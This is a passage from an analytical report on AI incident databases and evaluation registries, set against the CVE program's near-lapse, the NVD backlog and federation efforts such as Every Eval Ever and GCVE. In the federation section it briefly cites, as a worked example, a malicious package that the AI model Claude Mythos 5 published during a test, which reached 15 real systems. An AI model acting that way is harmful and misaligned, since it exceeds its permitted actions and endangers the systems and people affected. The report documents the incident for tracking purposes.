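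Criticism seems to have had more effect than competition. Singh and colleagues believe that Cohere's questions in November 2024 partly prompted Arena to publish its testing policy the next month. After their paper came out, LMArena promised, and later introduced, clearer rules on retired models and a warning on some scores. It didn't accept the recommendations that would have restricted its customers most. Despite the dispute, its valuation rose about fivefold between May 2025 and October 2026.

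The critics could make their case because they had data from battles that Arena had released, others they had collected from its website, and Cohere's records of its own models. Running a rival leaderboard with its own voters couldn't have revealed how many private versions Meta was testing on Arena. For that kind of problem, requiring Arena to disclose more would probably help more than starting another leaderboard.

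## Lock-in and the near-lapse of the CVE program

Lock-in is a state in which leaving a system costs users more than staying, even when a better one exists. A system can be dominant without locking in its users. Arena has a lot of power over AI developers, but someone who only reads its rankings can switch to another leaderboard for free. A company that has stored thousands of a database's record numbers in its own software would have to spend much more to leave.

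Part of the cost of switching depends on whether other users switch too. Suppose a better database would save each of 100 companies $10,000 a year for five years, and switching would cost each of them $30,000. If they all switch together, each gains $20,000. But a company that switches alone also has to spend $8,000 a year translating the old numbers its suppliers still use, so it loses $20,000. Each company therefore has good reason to wait for the others, and none of them switches.

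### Where lock-in comes from

Identifiers are often the biggest obstacle to switching databases. An insurer that has filed 3,000 claims under one database's incident numbers would have to match every claim to a new number, and it couldn't change a law that cites the old ones. A new database also can't show a ten-year trend until somebody copies or recreates the old records. Staff habits are a smaller obstacle. Analysts who have spent years rating severity on one scale will be slower and less consistent on another.

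The keeper can make lock-in worse with a license that forbids copying, or a website that shows one record at a time with no way to export the rest. These barriers are the easiest to remove, since the keeper can usually do it alone. Even when a keeper releases all its data freely, identifiers and history still tie users to it.

People also stay with a service because it is good, so the number of users doesn't show whether they are loyal or locked in. If newcomers with no old records pick a rival while established users stay, the established users are probably locked in. This comparison can miss lock-in when everyone's suppliers use the same system, because newcomers will then choose it too, whatever they think of it. Another sign of lock-in is that users complain but stay when the service gets worse, whereas those who were there for its quality leave.

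### How a software flaw gets its number and details

Software security offers the best-documented case. The CVE program has numbered software flaws since 1999. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it to an organization authorized to assign numbers, often the company that made the software. The organization then assigns one, such as CVE-2017-0144, and publishes a short record. More than 530 organizations could do this in August 2026, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). They include software companies, research groups and national cybersecurity agencies, and each covers its own area.

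Their shared list, though, has one operator and one main funder. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the program under a contract with the US cybersecurity agency CISA. A board of volunteers, mostly from the security industry, advises MITRE, which makes the final decisions.

NIST, the US standards institute, runs the separate National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which copies each new CVE record within about an hour. Analysts then add a severity score, the type of weakness, links to further information and a list of affected product versions in a format that software can read. A hospital's security software can compare that list with the programs on the hospital's computers and warn staff about a match, but without the list somebody has to read the records to find matches.

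### The NVD backlog

The NVD's analysts generally kept up until February 2024, when their contract lapsed. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), NIST needed a new contractor because a larger company had bought the old one, and only small businesses were eligible for the contract. Managers had known about this since July 2022. CISA had also provided nearly $3.8 million in fiscal year 2023, about half of the NVD's funding, but didn't renew that support for 2024.

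Enrichment almost stopped. NIST signed a new contract in May 2024, but the new team didn't finish training until November. NIST had announced that it would clear the backlog by the end of September, but the backlog grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

On April 15, 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich, or add details to, every flaw listed in the NVD. The database still lists them all, but NIST (2026) gives priority to those with the greatest potential for widespread harm. It moved backlogged flaws published before March 1 into a category called "Not Scheduled". Users can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular flaw, and it will do so if it has the resources. The change made NIST's workload more realistic, but most of the old records still lack the details that users were waiting for.

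The backlog also shows how far users were locked in. The Office of Inspector General surveyed people who had signed an open letter complaining about the NVD in 2024. Three-quarters of respondents said they had relied on it less since the backlog began, but 80% agreed that it still provided unique data. The signatories were already critics, so users in general may have cut back less.

How easily users could leave the NVD depended on what they used it for. Severity scores were available elsewhere, since nearly 80% of the organizations in the CVE program were supplying their own by August 2025. Lists of affected products were harder to replace. Only NIST maintains the dictionary of standard product names. It has also been the only federal source of these lists since December 2024, when CISA stopped making them, partly because they took so long to produce.

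### The contract that nearly lapsed

On April 15, 2025, MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum warned the CVE board in a letter that the contract to run CVE would expire the next day. A board member recalls in runZero's *CVE Marches On* (2025) that the letter leaked almost immediately. CISA extended the contract that night, and numbering continued without a break.

Some board members had already announced a new organization, the CVE Foundation, to take over the program. Its launch statement, quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025), expressed long-standing concern about tying a global resource to a single government sponsor.

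The extension lasted 11 months, to March 16, 2026. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025) puts the contract's value at $57.8 million and quotes Barsoum saying that CISA had "identified incremental funding". But Hartman, then CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, denied in *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program* that there had been a funding issue and blamed contract administration. Both accounts could be true if CISA had the money but hadn't committed it in time. In either case, a delay inside one agency came within hours of stopping a service that the whole industry used.

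The program's funding now looks safer. The CVE Board (2026) minutes for January 21 record an assurance that funding would not lapse in March and that planning extended well beyond that month. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that CVE had moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. The CVE Foundation began to reconsider its plans.

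It's hard to judge how secure the arrangement is, because the contract is secret even from the board. One member repeatedly asked to see it, and MITRE refused, citing legal protections. And a budget line protects CVE only as long as CISA's leaders and Congress keep it.

### A proposed law on CISA's role

Two Democratic members of Congress, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, proposed putting CVE into law through an amendment to the annual defense bill. According to runZero (2026), the amendment would make CISA the program's legal operator instead of only its sponsor. A new board of up to 15 members would set policy. CISA's director would appoint the rotating members, including at least five from the existing board, and could remove members only for specific causes such as neglect of duty. The program's money would remain available until CISA spent it instead of expiring at the end of a fiscal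 year.

That last provision would help most in a repeat of April 2025. The other provisions involve trade-offs. The current board can only advise, and the runZero article, written by a board member, argues that the board should have real power to demand better records. But the article also warns that explicit US control could lead other countries to set up their own numbering systems. CISA likes the idea of legal recognition, but one of its officials told a conference in August that overly detailed rules could make the program harder to adapt.

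The amendment has stalled. The House Rules Committee included it in a package in June, but the House voted down the procedural rule for that package. According to Government Executive, the committee then didn't select the amendment for a vote in July. The House later passed its defense bill, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The Senate text didn't mention CVE over the summer, so negotiators would probably have to add the proposal to the final bill. Otherwise, its supporters could try again in the new Congress.

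### Why users could not simply switch

If CVE had stopped on April 16, 2025, and another organization had opened a better list the next day, everyone who used CVE numbers would have had to adopt the new numbers at about the same time or spend time translating them. The old records would have survived, because the NVD and many companies held copies. But security software, software makers' warnings and government rules all referred to flaws by CVE number. For example, when the inspector general's report came out, federal agencies had two weeks to fix any flaw on CISA's list of flaws that attackers were exploiting, and that list uses CVE numbers.

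Translating between numbering systems also introduces mistakes. An average of nearly 7,900 new CVE records appeared each month in the first eight and a half months of 2026. If two systems each covered all of them and 1% of the links between the systems were wrong, there would be about 79 new mismatches a month. A hospital could install the fix for one flaw and believe it had fixed another.

Adam Shostack, who helped create CVE, argues in Socket's *CISA Extends MITRE Contract* that CVE's value lies in being a stable way to cross-reference other databases and tools. Shostack adds that assigning unique numbers consistently is "harder than you'd expect". Somebody has to decide whether two reports describe the same flaw, and others have to accept the decision.

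The backup plans mostly kept CVE's numbers. The security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of them in case the program faltered, and the EU's vulnerability database also relies on them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes an international successor with broader funding that would keep every existing identifier and start from the same record format. Users therefore seem much more locked in to the numbers than to MITRE or CISA. A new operator could take over without most users having to change anything, as long as everyone agreed who would issue new numbers.

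That agreement would be the difficult part. If MITRE and the CVE Foundation had both tried to continue the list, they could have given one flaw two numbers or used the same number for different flaws. The institute also complains that the program's annual budget and the status of its intellectual property are unclear. A successor would struggle to raise enough money without knowing the budget, and might face a legal dispute over the intellectual property.

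CISA opposes handing the program to anyone else, arguing that private organizations have conflicts of interest and may put shareholders ahead of national security. This is a fair objection to a takeover by a security company, but it doesn't apply in the same way to the institute's proposal. A body funded jointly by governments, philanthropies and industry wouldn't need shareholders, though its funders could still disagree about priorities.

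### Too few rivals or too many flaws

CVE's critics complain about both its funding and the quality of its records. In September 2025, CISA (2025) said the program had to move from a "Growth Era" to one focused on trust, responsiveness and data quality. A year later, CISA published a framework covering governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records.

Experts mostly liked the aims but doubted that the framework would achieve them. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), Tom Alrich, who works on a standard for identifying software, objects that nothing in the framework would fix CVE's most important problem, which is that a large and growing share of new records don't identify the affected software in machine-readable form. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck points out that CISA could already measure many of its proposed signs of success but doesn't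 publish them. In IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026), the consultant Cian Heasley notes the framework's lack of deadlines.

A missing product identifier is a serious gap now that the NVD no longer fills it for every flaw. If the original record doesn't name the product in a standard form and NIST doesn't schedule the flaw for enrichment, a security scanner may never connect the flaw with the computers that have it.

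One explanation is that CVE and the NVD have no rivals to push them to do better. The other is volume. Submissions to the NVD rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Starks reports over 67,000 new CVEs by mid-September 2026, and AI is helping researchers find flaws faster. A forecast cited by IT Pro puts the year's total at 96,000, close to what the pace up to September would produce.

The backlog gives a partial test of the two explanations. To meet its September 2024 target, NIST needed to process about 6,200 flaws a month for four months. Of these, 3,250 a month would have come from the 13,000 already waiting, which implies that about 2,950 new ones were arriving each month. The Office of Inspector General estimated that a fully trained team working only on enrichment could have processed about 5,300 a month. At that rate NIST would have missed its target but cleared the backlog in about five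 and a half months. So in 2024 the late contract and the analysts' other duties contributed more to the backlog than volume did.

By 2026 the same team would have been overwhelmed, because new flaws were arriving at nearly 7,900 a month, about 50% more than the team's estimated maximum. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, a record, but that is less than half the number forecast for 2026. Better management could have postponed the problem, but NIST now needs more automation or more help from the organizations that submit the records.

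The NVD gained a partial rival in May 2024, when CISA started its own enrichment program. The two agencies didn't coordinate, and NIST didn't fully use CISA's data until March 2025, because its system couldn't show which agency had supplied which data. The Office of Inspector General found at least 21,000 cases in which both agencies had done the same task for the same flaw, which cost NIST about $200,000.

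That is less than $10 per duplicate, which could be worth paying if anyone used the second result as a check. Severity scores need that kind of check. When the office's own specialists scored 69 flaws twice, the two scorers chose the same set of ratings for only eight flaws, or 12%. This is a strict standard, since each set contains eight ratings. Two people who agreed on each rating 77% of the time, independently of the others, would agree on all eight only about 12% of the time. Their final scores could often be close even when the ratings differed, but scoring clearly involves a lot of judgment.

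NIST and CISA also used the same contractor, so their results were less independent than they looked. The office recommended that NIST minimize its rescoring of flaws that already had a score, which would free up about $800,000 over two years. NIST replied that companies may score flaws in their own products too leniently, but it gave no evidence of bias. Rescoring a random fifth of these flaws, like the repeat readings in Gujarat, could check the companies' scores for perhaps $160,000.

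Competition might help less with the CVE list itself. If a second list demanded complete product information and CVE didn't, organizations in a hurry might use CVE. The missing information looks more like a failure to enforce standards, which one operator with clear authority could fix. A lack of accountability probably makes this worse, because outsiders can't see the contract, the board can't give orders, and unhappy users can't credibly threaten to leave.

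AI incident databases don't yet face anything like this volume. From May to July 2026, AIID added fewer incident numbers than CVE adds in an average day. But AIID's editors also do the enrichment, and a surge in incidents involving AI agents could produce a similar backlog.

### When an evaluation registry closes

Papers with Code, a popular registry of AI test results, has already disappeared. It linked research papers to their code and data, and for each test it listed the best scores and the papers that reported them. Its owner, Meta, closed it in July 2025, on the 24th or 25th according to Codesota's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*. The old address now leads to a page of trending papers run by Hugging Face, so links to the rankings in old articles no longer show the rankings.

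Most of the history survived because the site had published its data. Codesota's *Papers with Code · API* (2026) describes a final public copy on GitHub that contains papers, methods, datasets and evaluation results. Coursera's *Papers With Code* mentions a second copy that volunteers maintain on Hugging Face, which includes the links between papers and code. Neither copy has results from after July 2025, and programs that fetched new scores from the site needed another source.

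A historian can use the archive to find which model led a test in 2022, but it isn't much use to someone choosing a model today. Several services have tried to fill the gap. One of them, Codesota, calls its site a "calmer, stricter successor" in *Papers with Code* (2026), so it has an interest in emphasizing what users lost.

Niels, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, has been rebuilding the service. AI agents read papers and generate the rankings, which he checks. The first version covered only high-impact papers. The rebuild is a good sign for anyone worried about lock-in, because AI makes it much easier to recreate missing history. But a project that depends on one person to verify results could easily stall or close as well.

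Hugging Face also retired its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2025. It ran its own tests on models that anyone could download, so a successor would need not only the old scores but also the same questions, software and settings, and the computers to test each new model. The choice of software alone can change a score, so even a small change in method could make new models look better or worse than old ones.

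Closing a leaderboard of that kind can still be the right decision. Fixed tests become less informative as models improve or memorize the questions, and users who stay with an old ranking because all their past results are on it may be better off without it. A list of identifiers, by contrast, benefits from age, and a CVE number from 2017 is as useful for naming that flaw now as it was then.

### A test for lock-in

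Four questions show how easily users could leave an incident database or evaluation registry, or carry on if it closed:

- Does an open license let anyone copy, change and republish the records?
- Can anyone export all of them, with their history and settings, in a format that software can read?
- Can other organizations keep using the identifiers after the original keeper has gone?
- Does another organization have the money, staff and legal right to take over?

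Papers with Code made its data easy to export but had no successor ready. CVE's records are easy to download and other databases already use its numbers, but the status of its intellectual property is unclear, and the CVE Foundation had only just announced itself when the contract nearly lapsed. AIID also lets anyone download its data, and other projects already use its incident numbers. Because AIID depends on grants and sponsors, the question of who would take it over is more urgent.

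A keeper could check its answers with a drill. Once a year, an outside team would rebuild the database from the latest export, add a week's new records and see whether users' software still worked. If the team had to ask the keeper for a missing file, a password or permission, the keeper would know what to fix.

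## Federation through shared identifiers and formats

If an outside team can rebuild a database from its exports, other databases can use those exports while the original is still running. Federating databases this way gives users something close to a single list without merging the organizations that run them.

Federation requires a common identifier, a minimum set of fields, translation between formats, a way to match duplicates, and corrections that reach every copy. The malicious software package that Claude Mythos 5 published during a test shows what each involves.

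### One record in two databases

AIID lists the package as Incident 1628. To import that record, the OECD's monitor, AIM, would first need a label that makes sense outside AIID. McGregor and colleagues proposed one in 2022, with the form NAMESPACE:INCIDENT#.VARIANT#. The namespace identifies the organization that assigned the number, so the incident would be AIID:1628, and a later variant might be AIID:1628.2. AIID was the only namespace at the time, but they expected others, such as country codes.

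A namespace stops two databases from using the same label for different incidents, but they can still give the same incident different labels, such as AIID:1628 and OECD:5000. Somebody has to record that both labels refer to the same event.

AIM would then have to translate AIID's fields into its own. Titles and descriptions are easy to copy, but severity is harder. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes AIM's severity field as mostly concerning physical harm, with options such as hazard, injury and death. The package ran on 15 real systems but didn't injure anyone, so none of those options fits well. Marking the field as missing would be safer, as *The Agent Incident Registry* does when its sources don't support an answer.

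The next step is to check for duplicates. AIM already has an entry that covers this break-in and two others. If its staff marked that entry as the same event as both AIID:1627 and AIID:1628, software would treat those two AIID incidents as the same event too. The link should instead show that AIM's entry includes both. These links would also have to work in the other direction, because Mengesha and colleagues found that AIID sometimes gives a cluster of related events a single title.

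Matching whole databases requires far more comparisons. In mid-2026 AIID had 1,460 incidents and AIM had 9,218, or about 13.5 million possible pairs. Software that wrongly linked only one pair in 100,000 would still make about 135 false links. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) treats a similar task as a search for the existing AIID incidents closest in meaning to a new report. This leaves far fewer pairs to check, but they are also the pairs the software is most likely to link wrongly, so an editor should probably approve the links.

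Finally, suppose Anthropic found that the package had run on 17 systems. AIID could correct its record within minutes, but the copies in other databases would still show the old number. If the databases formed a chain, each copying from the one before it once a month, the correction would take about six weeks on average, and up to three months, to reach a database three steps from AIID. Copying directly from AIID would cut the average to two weeks. AIID would also have to send a notice when it withdrew a record, because other databases might keep their copies if the original disappeared.

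### The OECD framework and the standards based on it

The OECD has tried to give incident databases a common set of fields. Perset, Aranda and Rispal collected 88 possible fields from AIID, AIM, a portal for product recalls and an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of these sources and added 19 others they considered essential.

Only seven of the 29 fields are mandatory: the title, the description, the AI system's role, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. Having few mandatory fields makes it easier to report an incident. But the details that would help most in finding duplicates are all optional: the date, the country, the name of the AI system and the company behind it.

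The framework also has no field for an identifier, although AIM's own records have ID numbers. A submitter could include a link to AIID's page as supporting material, but there would be no machine-readable way to show whether the linked incident was the same one or a similar one.

*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026), from the European standards body ETSI, turns the OECD's fields into a format for software, apparently with some mistakes. The severity options include "incident" twice and omit "disaster", and the list of AI tasks omits "content generation", which would cover deepfakes. People can type in their own answers, but a search for the standard option would miss those reports. The printed schema also lacks several commas, so each developer would have to repair it before software could read it.

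ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) describes directories that would help people find incident databases. An entry needs only the format version, the type of resource, a name, an address and a contact. Anyone can keep a directory and copy entries from others, so no single organization has to run a master list. Part 1 defines an identifier for AI incidents but gives it no field. A researcher could therefore use a directory to find AIID and AIM without learning which of their records describe the same event.

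An international standard is still being drafted. Garris explains in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* that in 2025 the OECD asked a joint committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, to build on its framework. The working draft has 36 fields and a target date of October 2027. It covers near misses, which the OECD's definition of an incident excludes. It doesn't specify who should run a reporting system or who should receive the reports.

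Perset and colleagues argue that countries should align their reporting now because doing so later would be costly. The same reasoning applies to identifiers. Adding an identifier field to a draft takes little work, but if ISO adds one in 2030, someone will have to match several years of old records by hand.

### Why incident databases haven't federated

McGregor, AIID's founder, had hoped that companies and governments would collect incidents and share them. In June 2026, he concluded that this federation "has not materialized in the way we hoped" and gave three main reasons.

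The first is liability, because a company's record of a harm can help someone sue it. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 other lawsuits were awaiting the outcome. McGregor notes that many companies do collect complaints, bug reports and model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without being labeled as harms.

Politics also makes it harder for governments to collect incident reports. Most people accept that sharing information about security flaws helps both companies and the public, but a government that collects evidence of harm may increase the liabilities of powerful companies. McGregor points out that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's power to publish information about product hazards was hard-won and is still contested.

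The third reason is that security and safety specialists want different things from a report. The OECD website post *When it comes to AI incidents* contrasts attacks with accidents, such as a traffic camera that mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a license plate. It warns that the OECD framework lacks information needed for cybersecurity, which could put off security specialists. *Position* (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate taxonomy for AI security incidents, which software could read and link to existing databases. ETSI also found a split between the two groups and plans a separate security format.

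These reasons explain fairly well why companies and governments share so little, but not why AIID, AIM and AIAAIC haven't fully linked their own public records. All three rely heavily on published news, so linking two entries would reveal few new facts that a plaintiff could use. The difference between safety and security shouldn't matter much here either, because a number can be assigned to an accident as easily as to an attack. More likely, the records remain only partly linked because matching thousands of them takes time and nobody has been required or paid to do it.

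Liability may also be less of a barrier than McGregor suggests. Software companies assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products, even though those records could embarrass them. In Help Net Security's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is now an EU obligation*, Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho of ENISA recalls that legal teams also worried about reputation and liability when vulnerabilities were disclosed. Some industries have since adapted quickly, while others are still building the necessary processes and confidence. The comparison is imperfect because a flaw may not have hurt anyone, whereas an incident report often describes a person who could sue.

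The EU and California require some reports despite political resistance, but most of these reports stay secret, so the laws haven't created a federation.

McGregor advises companies to record incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make their products safer and prevent repeat accidents within each company, but it would probably do less to build a shared database, because a company could follow the advice fully and still share nothing with other developers.

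McGregor suggests that governments start with AI security incidents, label them clearly as such, and expand later. This seems politically realistic and would cover the Mythos 5 package. It would initially leave out chatbots that encourage self-harm and the 20 visa applications, and governments might never expand to include them.

AIID and the OECD could make progress without either remedy by publishing a table that matches their existing incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues have already compared the databases with their software, so editors would have a starting point.

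### How Every Eval Ever combines test results

Evaluation registries have made more progress. The repository Every Eval Ever, launched in February 2026, had collected more than 200,000 results by May. Batzner and colleagues count 22,235 models, 2,273 tests and 31 original formats in the repository.

Each record describes one run, including who produced the result, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the settings and what the score means. It also specifies whether a lower score is better, because 0.31 might be good on a test of toxic language but poor on a programming test. A separate file can hold the individual questions and answers. Few fields are mandatory, so contributors can add old results even if some details are missing.

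Software converts results from three widely used testing programs, HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI, and volunteers have written converters for many leaderboards. Conversion can be difficult even when two programs use the same word. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a language model predicts a text. One program divides the model's total error by the number of tokens (the pieces of text the model reads), while another divides it by the number of words:

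perplexity per token = *e*^(*L*/*T*)

perplexity per word = *e*^(*L*/*W*)

Llama-2-7B scored 5.47 when the score was based on average error per token and 8.79 when it was based on average error per word, although its predictions were the same. Raising the first score to the power of the number of tokens divided by the number of words, about 1.28 here, gives the second. Without that ratio, a reader might think that one of the testers had made a mistake.

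Every Eval Ever gives each run a random identifier rather than matching equivalent runs, so it can keep both of LLaMA 65B's conflicting MMLU scores. The submission software warns about likely duplicates but doesn't reject them. Maintainers can ask for more information or mark a record as disputed, but they don't choose between two valid methods.

Because the repository keeps everything, users have to find the duplicates themselves. In a list of the repository's most frequently tested models, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" is seventh with 610 runs and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" is eighth with 604. Counted together, they would be second, three runs ahead of GPT-4.

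Contributors can't edit a record after the repository accepts it. To correct an error, they add a new record, and the two versions link to each other. A retracted record stays in place with a warning and the reason for the retraction, so readers can still check a study that used it. This system preserves evidence well, but Batzner and colleagues describe it as a proposal because no dispute has tested it yet.

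Anyone can propose a major change to the schema, and the community then discusses it. A small group of core maintainers has the final say on contested decisions. If they can't agree, they take a majority vote and record the dissenting views. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the original schema, and about 110 others gave informal comments.

The common format doesn't recover details that testers never recorded. About 98% of runs don't identify the service that ran the model. That figure depends heavily on the largest sources, but the average is still 73% when each of the 31 formats counts equally. The repository is also less diverse than its size suggests, since 71% of its runs come from alphaXiv, a website about research papers.

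Answers to individual questions can be very useful when they are available. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM tests and compared the individual answers with the official ones. On one reasoning test, the official results for the Pythia model consisted of empty answers, all scored as zero. The new run produced real answers, though most were still wrong. The two total scores alone would not have shown that the first run had failed.

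OpenEval is a second repository, organized around questions instead of runs. It holds more than 225,000 questions and eight million responses. Its question labels include the upload time, so a question that two people upload separately gets two labels. Every Eval Ever computes a hash from each question and its reference answer, so identical copies have the same hash. If OpenEval did the same, software could match many questions across the two repositories, but it would still miss copies with small differences in wording.

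### Posting the scores on Hugging Face

The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how contributors can show a score to more people. Hugging Face's Community Evals displays test results on each model's page and collects them into leaderboards. A converter takes the test, task, score and date from an Every Eval Ever record and adds a link to the full record. So far the converter supports MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE and GSM8K.

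Before posting, the converter checks the scores already on the model's page and those awaiting approval. It marks an identical score as already present and a different one as a conflict. A person then has to approve the submission. This prevents careless duplicates, but it also delays corrections. If a contributor replaced a wrong score in Every Eval Ever, the old one would stay on Hugging Face until somebody resolved the conflict.

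The converter can post scores only for models that have a page on Hugging Face. Many of the most frequently tested models, including GPT-4o, have no page there because their developers don't release them for download.

A model's developer can also reject a submission or hide a score on its own page, so a reader who looks only there might miss an unflattering result. The developer can't remove the original from Every Eval Ever, so keeping records in two places with different rules helps readers who know to check both.

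### European alternatives for software flaws

Software security has more experience with federation. After the CVE program's contract nearly lapsed in 2025, European organizations tried different ways to depend on it less.

The Global Cybersecurity Vulnerability Enumeration (GCVE) goes furthest toward federation, because its members can number flaws without central approval. Each number includes a code for the organization that issued it. The project reserves the code 0 for CVE, so CVE-2017-0144 becomes GCVE-0-2017-0144, and users can convert CVE numbers without a translation table. CIRCL, a computer security center in Luxembourg, runs a database that combines more than 25 public sources.

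If CIRCL's database failed, GCVE's members could keep issuing numbers. But two members might give the same flaw different numbers, and someone would then have to match the records. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Welcome Global Cybersecurity Vulnerability Enumeration Launch*, Natalie Page of the security company Talion supports the project but warns that it shouldn't confuse organizations or diverge from CVE.

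ENISA's EU vulnerability database takes a more cautious approach, giving flaws EU numbers, listing their CVE numbers alongside and merging information from other sources. In the Help Net Security interview, Carvalho says organizations can legitimately analyze the same flaw in different ways as long as they share an identifier. A Croatian energy company, for example, could use the CVE number to find the right records, the manufacturer's advice to fix the flaw and national guidance to decide how urgent it is.

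ENISA is also taking on more work inside CVE. In November 2025 it became a "root", which recruits, trains and supervises organizations that assign CVE numbers. Bada (2026) reports in *Comment l'ENISA est devenue un pivot du programme CVE en neuf mois* that ENISA had 20 organizations under it by August 6, 2026. It had recruited 12 itself and taken over eight from MITRE.

ENISA had earlier counted more than 90 European organizations eligible to move, so most have stayed with MITRE so far. DIVD, a Dutch group of security researchers, did move. It explains in *We have moved to ENISA as its Root CNA* that disclosing flaws is "way too important to rely on just one organisation in one country".

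The move makes DIVD only slightly less dependent on MITRE. The CVE Program places ENISA's root under MITRE's "top-level root", and CISA is still the only sponsor. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program* reports that ENISA hopes to become a top-level root in 2026 or early 2027. That would give ENISA a more equal role, but it wouldn't provide a second source of money for the shared list.

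A CVE shutdown would disrupt GCVE less than it would disrupt ENISA's work inside CVE, but ENISA's work is less likely to create duplicates. Europe can use both approaches, since an organization can assign CVE numbers and also take part in GCVE.

### The WHO's clinical trial platform

The World Health Organization's International Clinical Trials Registry Platform is an older federation. It resembles an evaluation registry more than an incident database, because each record covers a test that somebody chose to run. National and regional registries keep their own records and send copies to the WHO, where people can search them together. A full record has 24 standard items, including the sponsor, the treatment and the main outcome that the trial will measure.

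A trial with hospitals in Germany and the United States may appear in two registries under different numbers. The WHO's search platform can group the records if one lists the other's number. The WHO also offers a Universal Trial Number, but this helps only if the sponsor requests one and enters it in every registry. Researchers have found trials registered more than once with no link between the records, and records whose required items were blank or too vague to use.

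These problems persist even though sponsors have a strong reason to register. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish trials that the sponsor didn't register before enrolling patients. The journals accept registries that meet the WHO's standards, which gives new registries a reason to adopt the common format. AI developers, however, can publish a score anywhere without adding it to Every Eval Ever. AI registries that rely on volunteers will probably have more gaps than the WHO has, unless a major conference or government buyer requires a complete record.

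### Who controls a federation

A skeptic could object that federation only moves control to whoever maintains the schema or hosts the data. The table shows who does each in five cases.

| System | Who issues identifiers | Who sets the format | Who hosts the shared records |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE, including ENISA's root | More than 530 organizations, under CVE's rules | The CVE program | MITRE |
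| GCVE | Its members, independently | The GCVE project | CIRCL |
| Every Eval Ever | Software, at random for each run | Core maintainers, after public discussion | Hugging Face |
| WHO trial platform | Each registry; the WHO offers an additional number | The WHO | The WHO, with originals in each registry |
| OECD and ETSI incident formats | Nobody yet | The OECD and ETSI, with an ISO standard due in 2027 | Nobody; ETSI proposes directories |

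The objection is partly right. ETSI copied the OECD's choice of mandatory fields, and ISO's drafters want to remain compatible with the OECD framework. One organization's decision to make the date optional could therefore affect reports in many countries for years. Perset and colleagues allow others to make more fields mandatory, but an organization that required the date would still receive reports without it from everyone else.

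Hosting can also concentrate power. Hugging Face stores Every Eval Ever's data, runs Community Evals and supplied 12% of the repository's runs, and two of the paper's authors work there. There is no sign it has misused this position, but a website failure or a change in its terms could affect both the full records and the scores on model pages at once. A regularly updated copy with another host would remove most of that risk at little cost.

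Control over a format is harder to avoid, since members can't exchange records easily without agreeing on one, but it is much weaker than control over a merged database. If the OECD removed a category of harm from its framework, AIID could keep the category on its own site and publish a translation for everyone else. If AIID had merged into the OECD's monitor, AIID's editors would need the OECD's permission to keep the category.

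Members keep more freedom if the format has few mandatory fields, but those fields must be enough to match records. For AI incidents, a reasonable minimum would be an identifier, links to other databases' identifiers, the date, the AI system, the organizations involved and the date of the last correction. A database could enter "unknown" where necessary. Databases could share these fields without settling most of their disagreements about what counts as harm or how severe it was, so each could keep its own definitions and still show which of its records also appear elsewhere.
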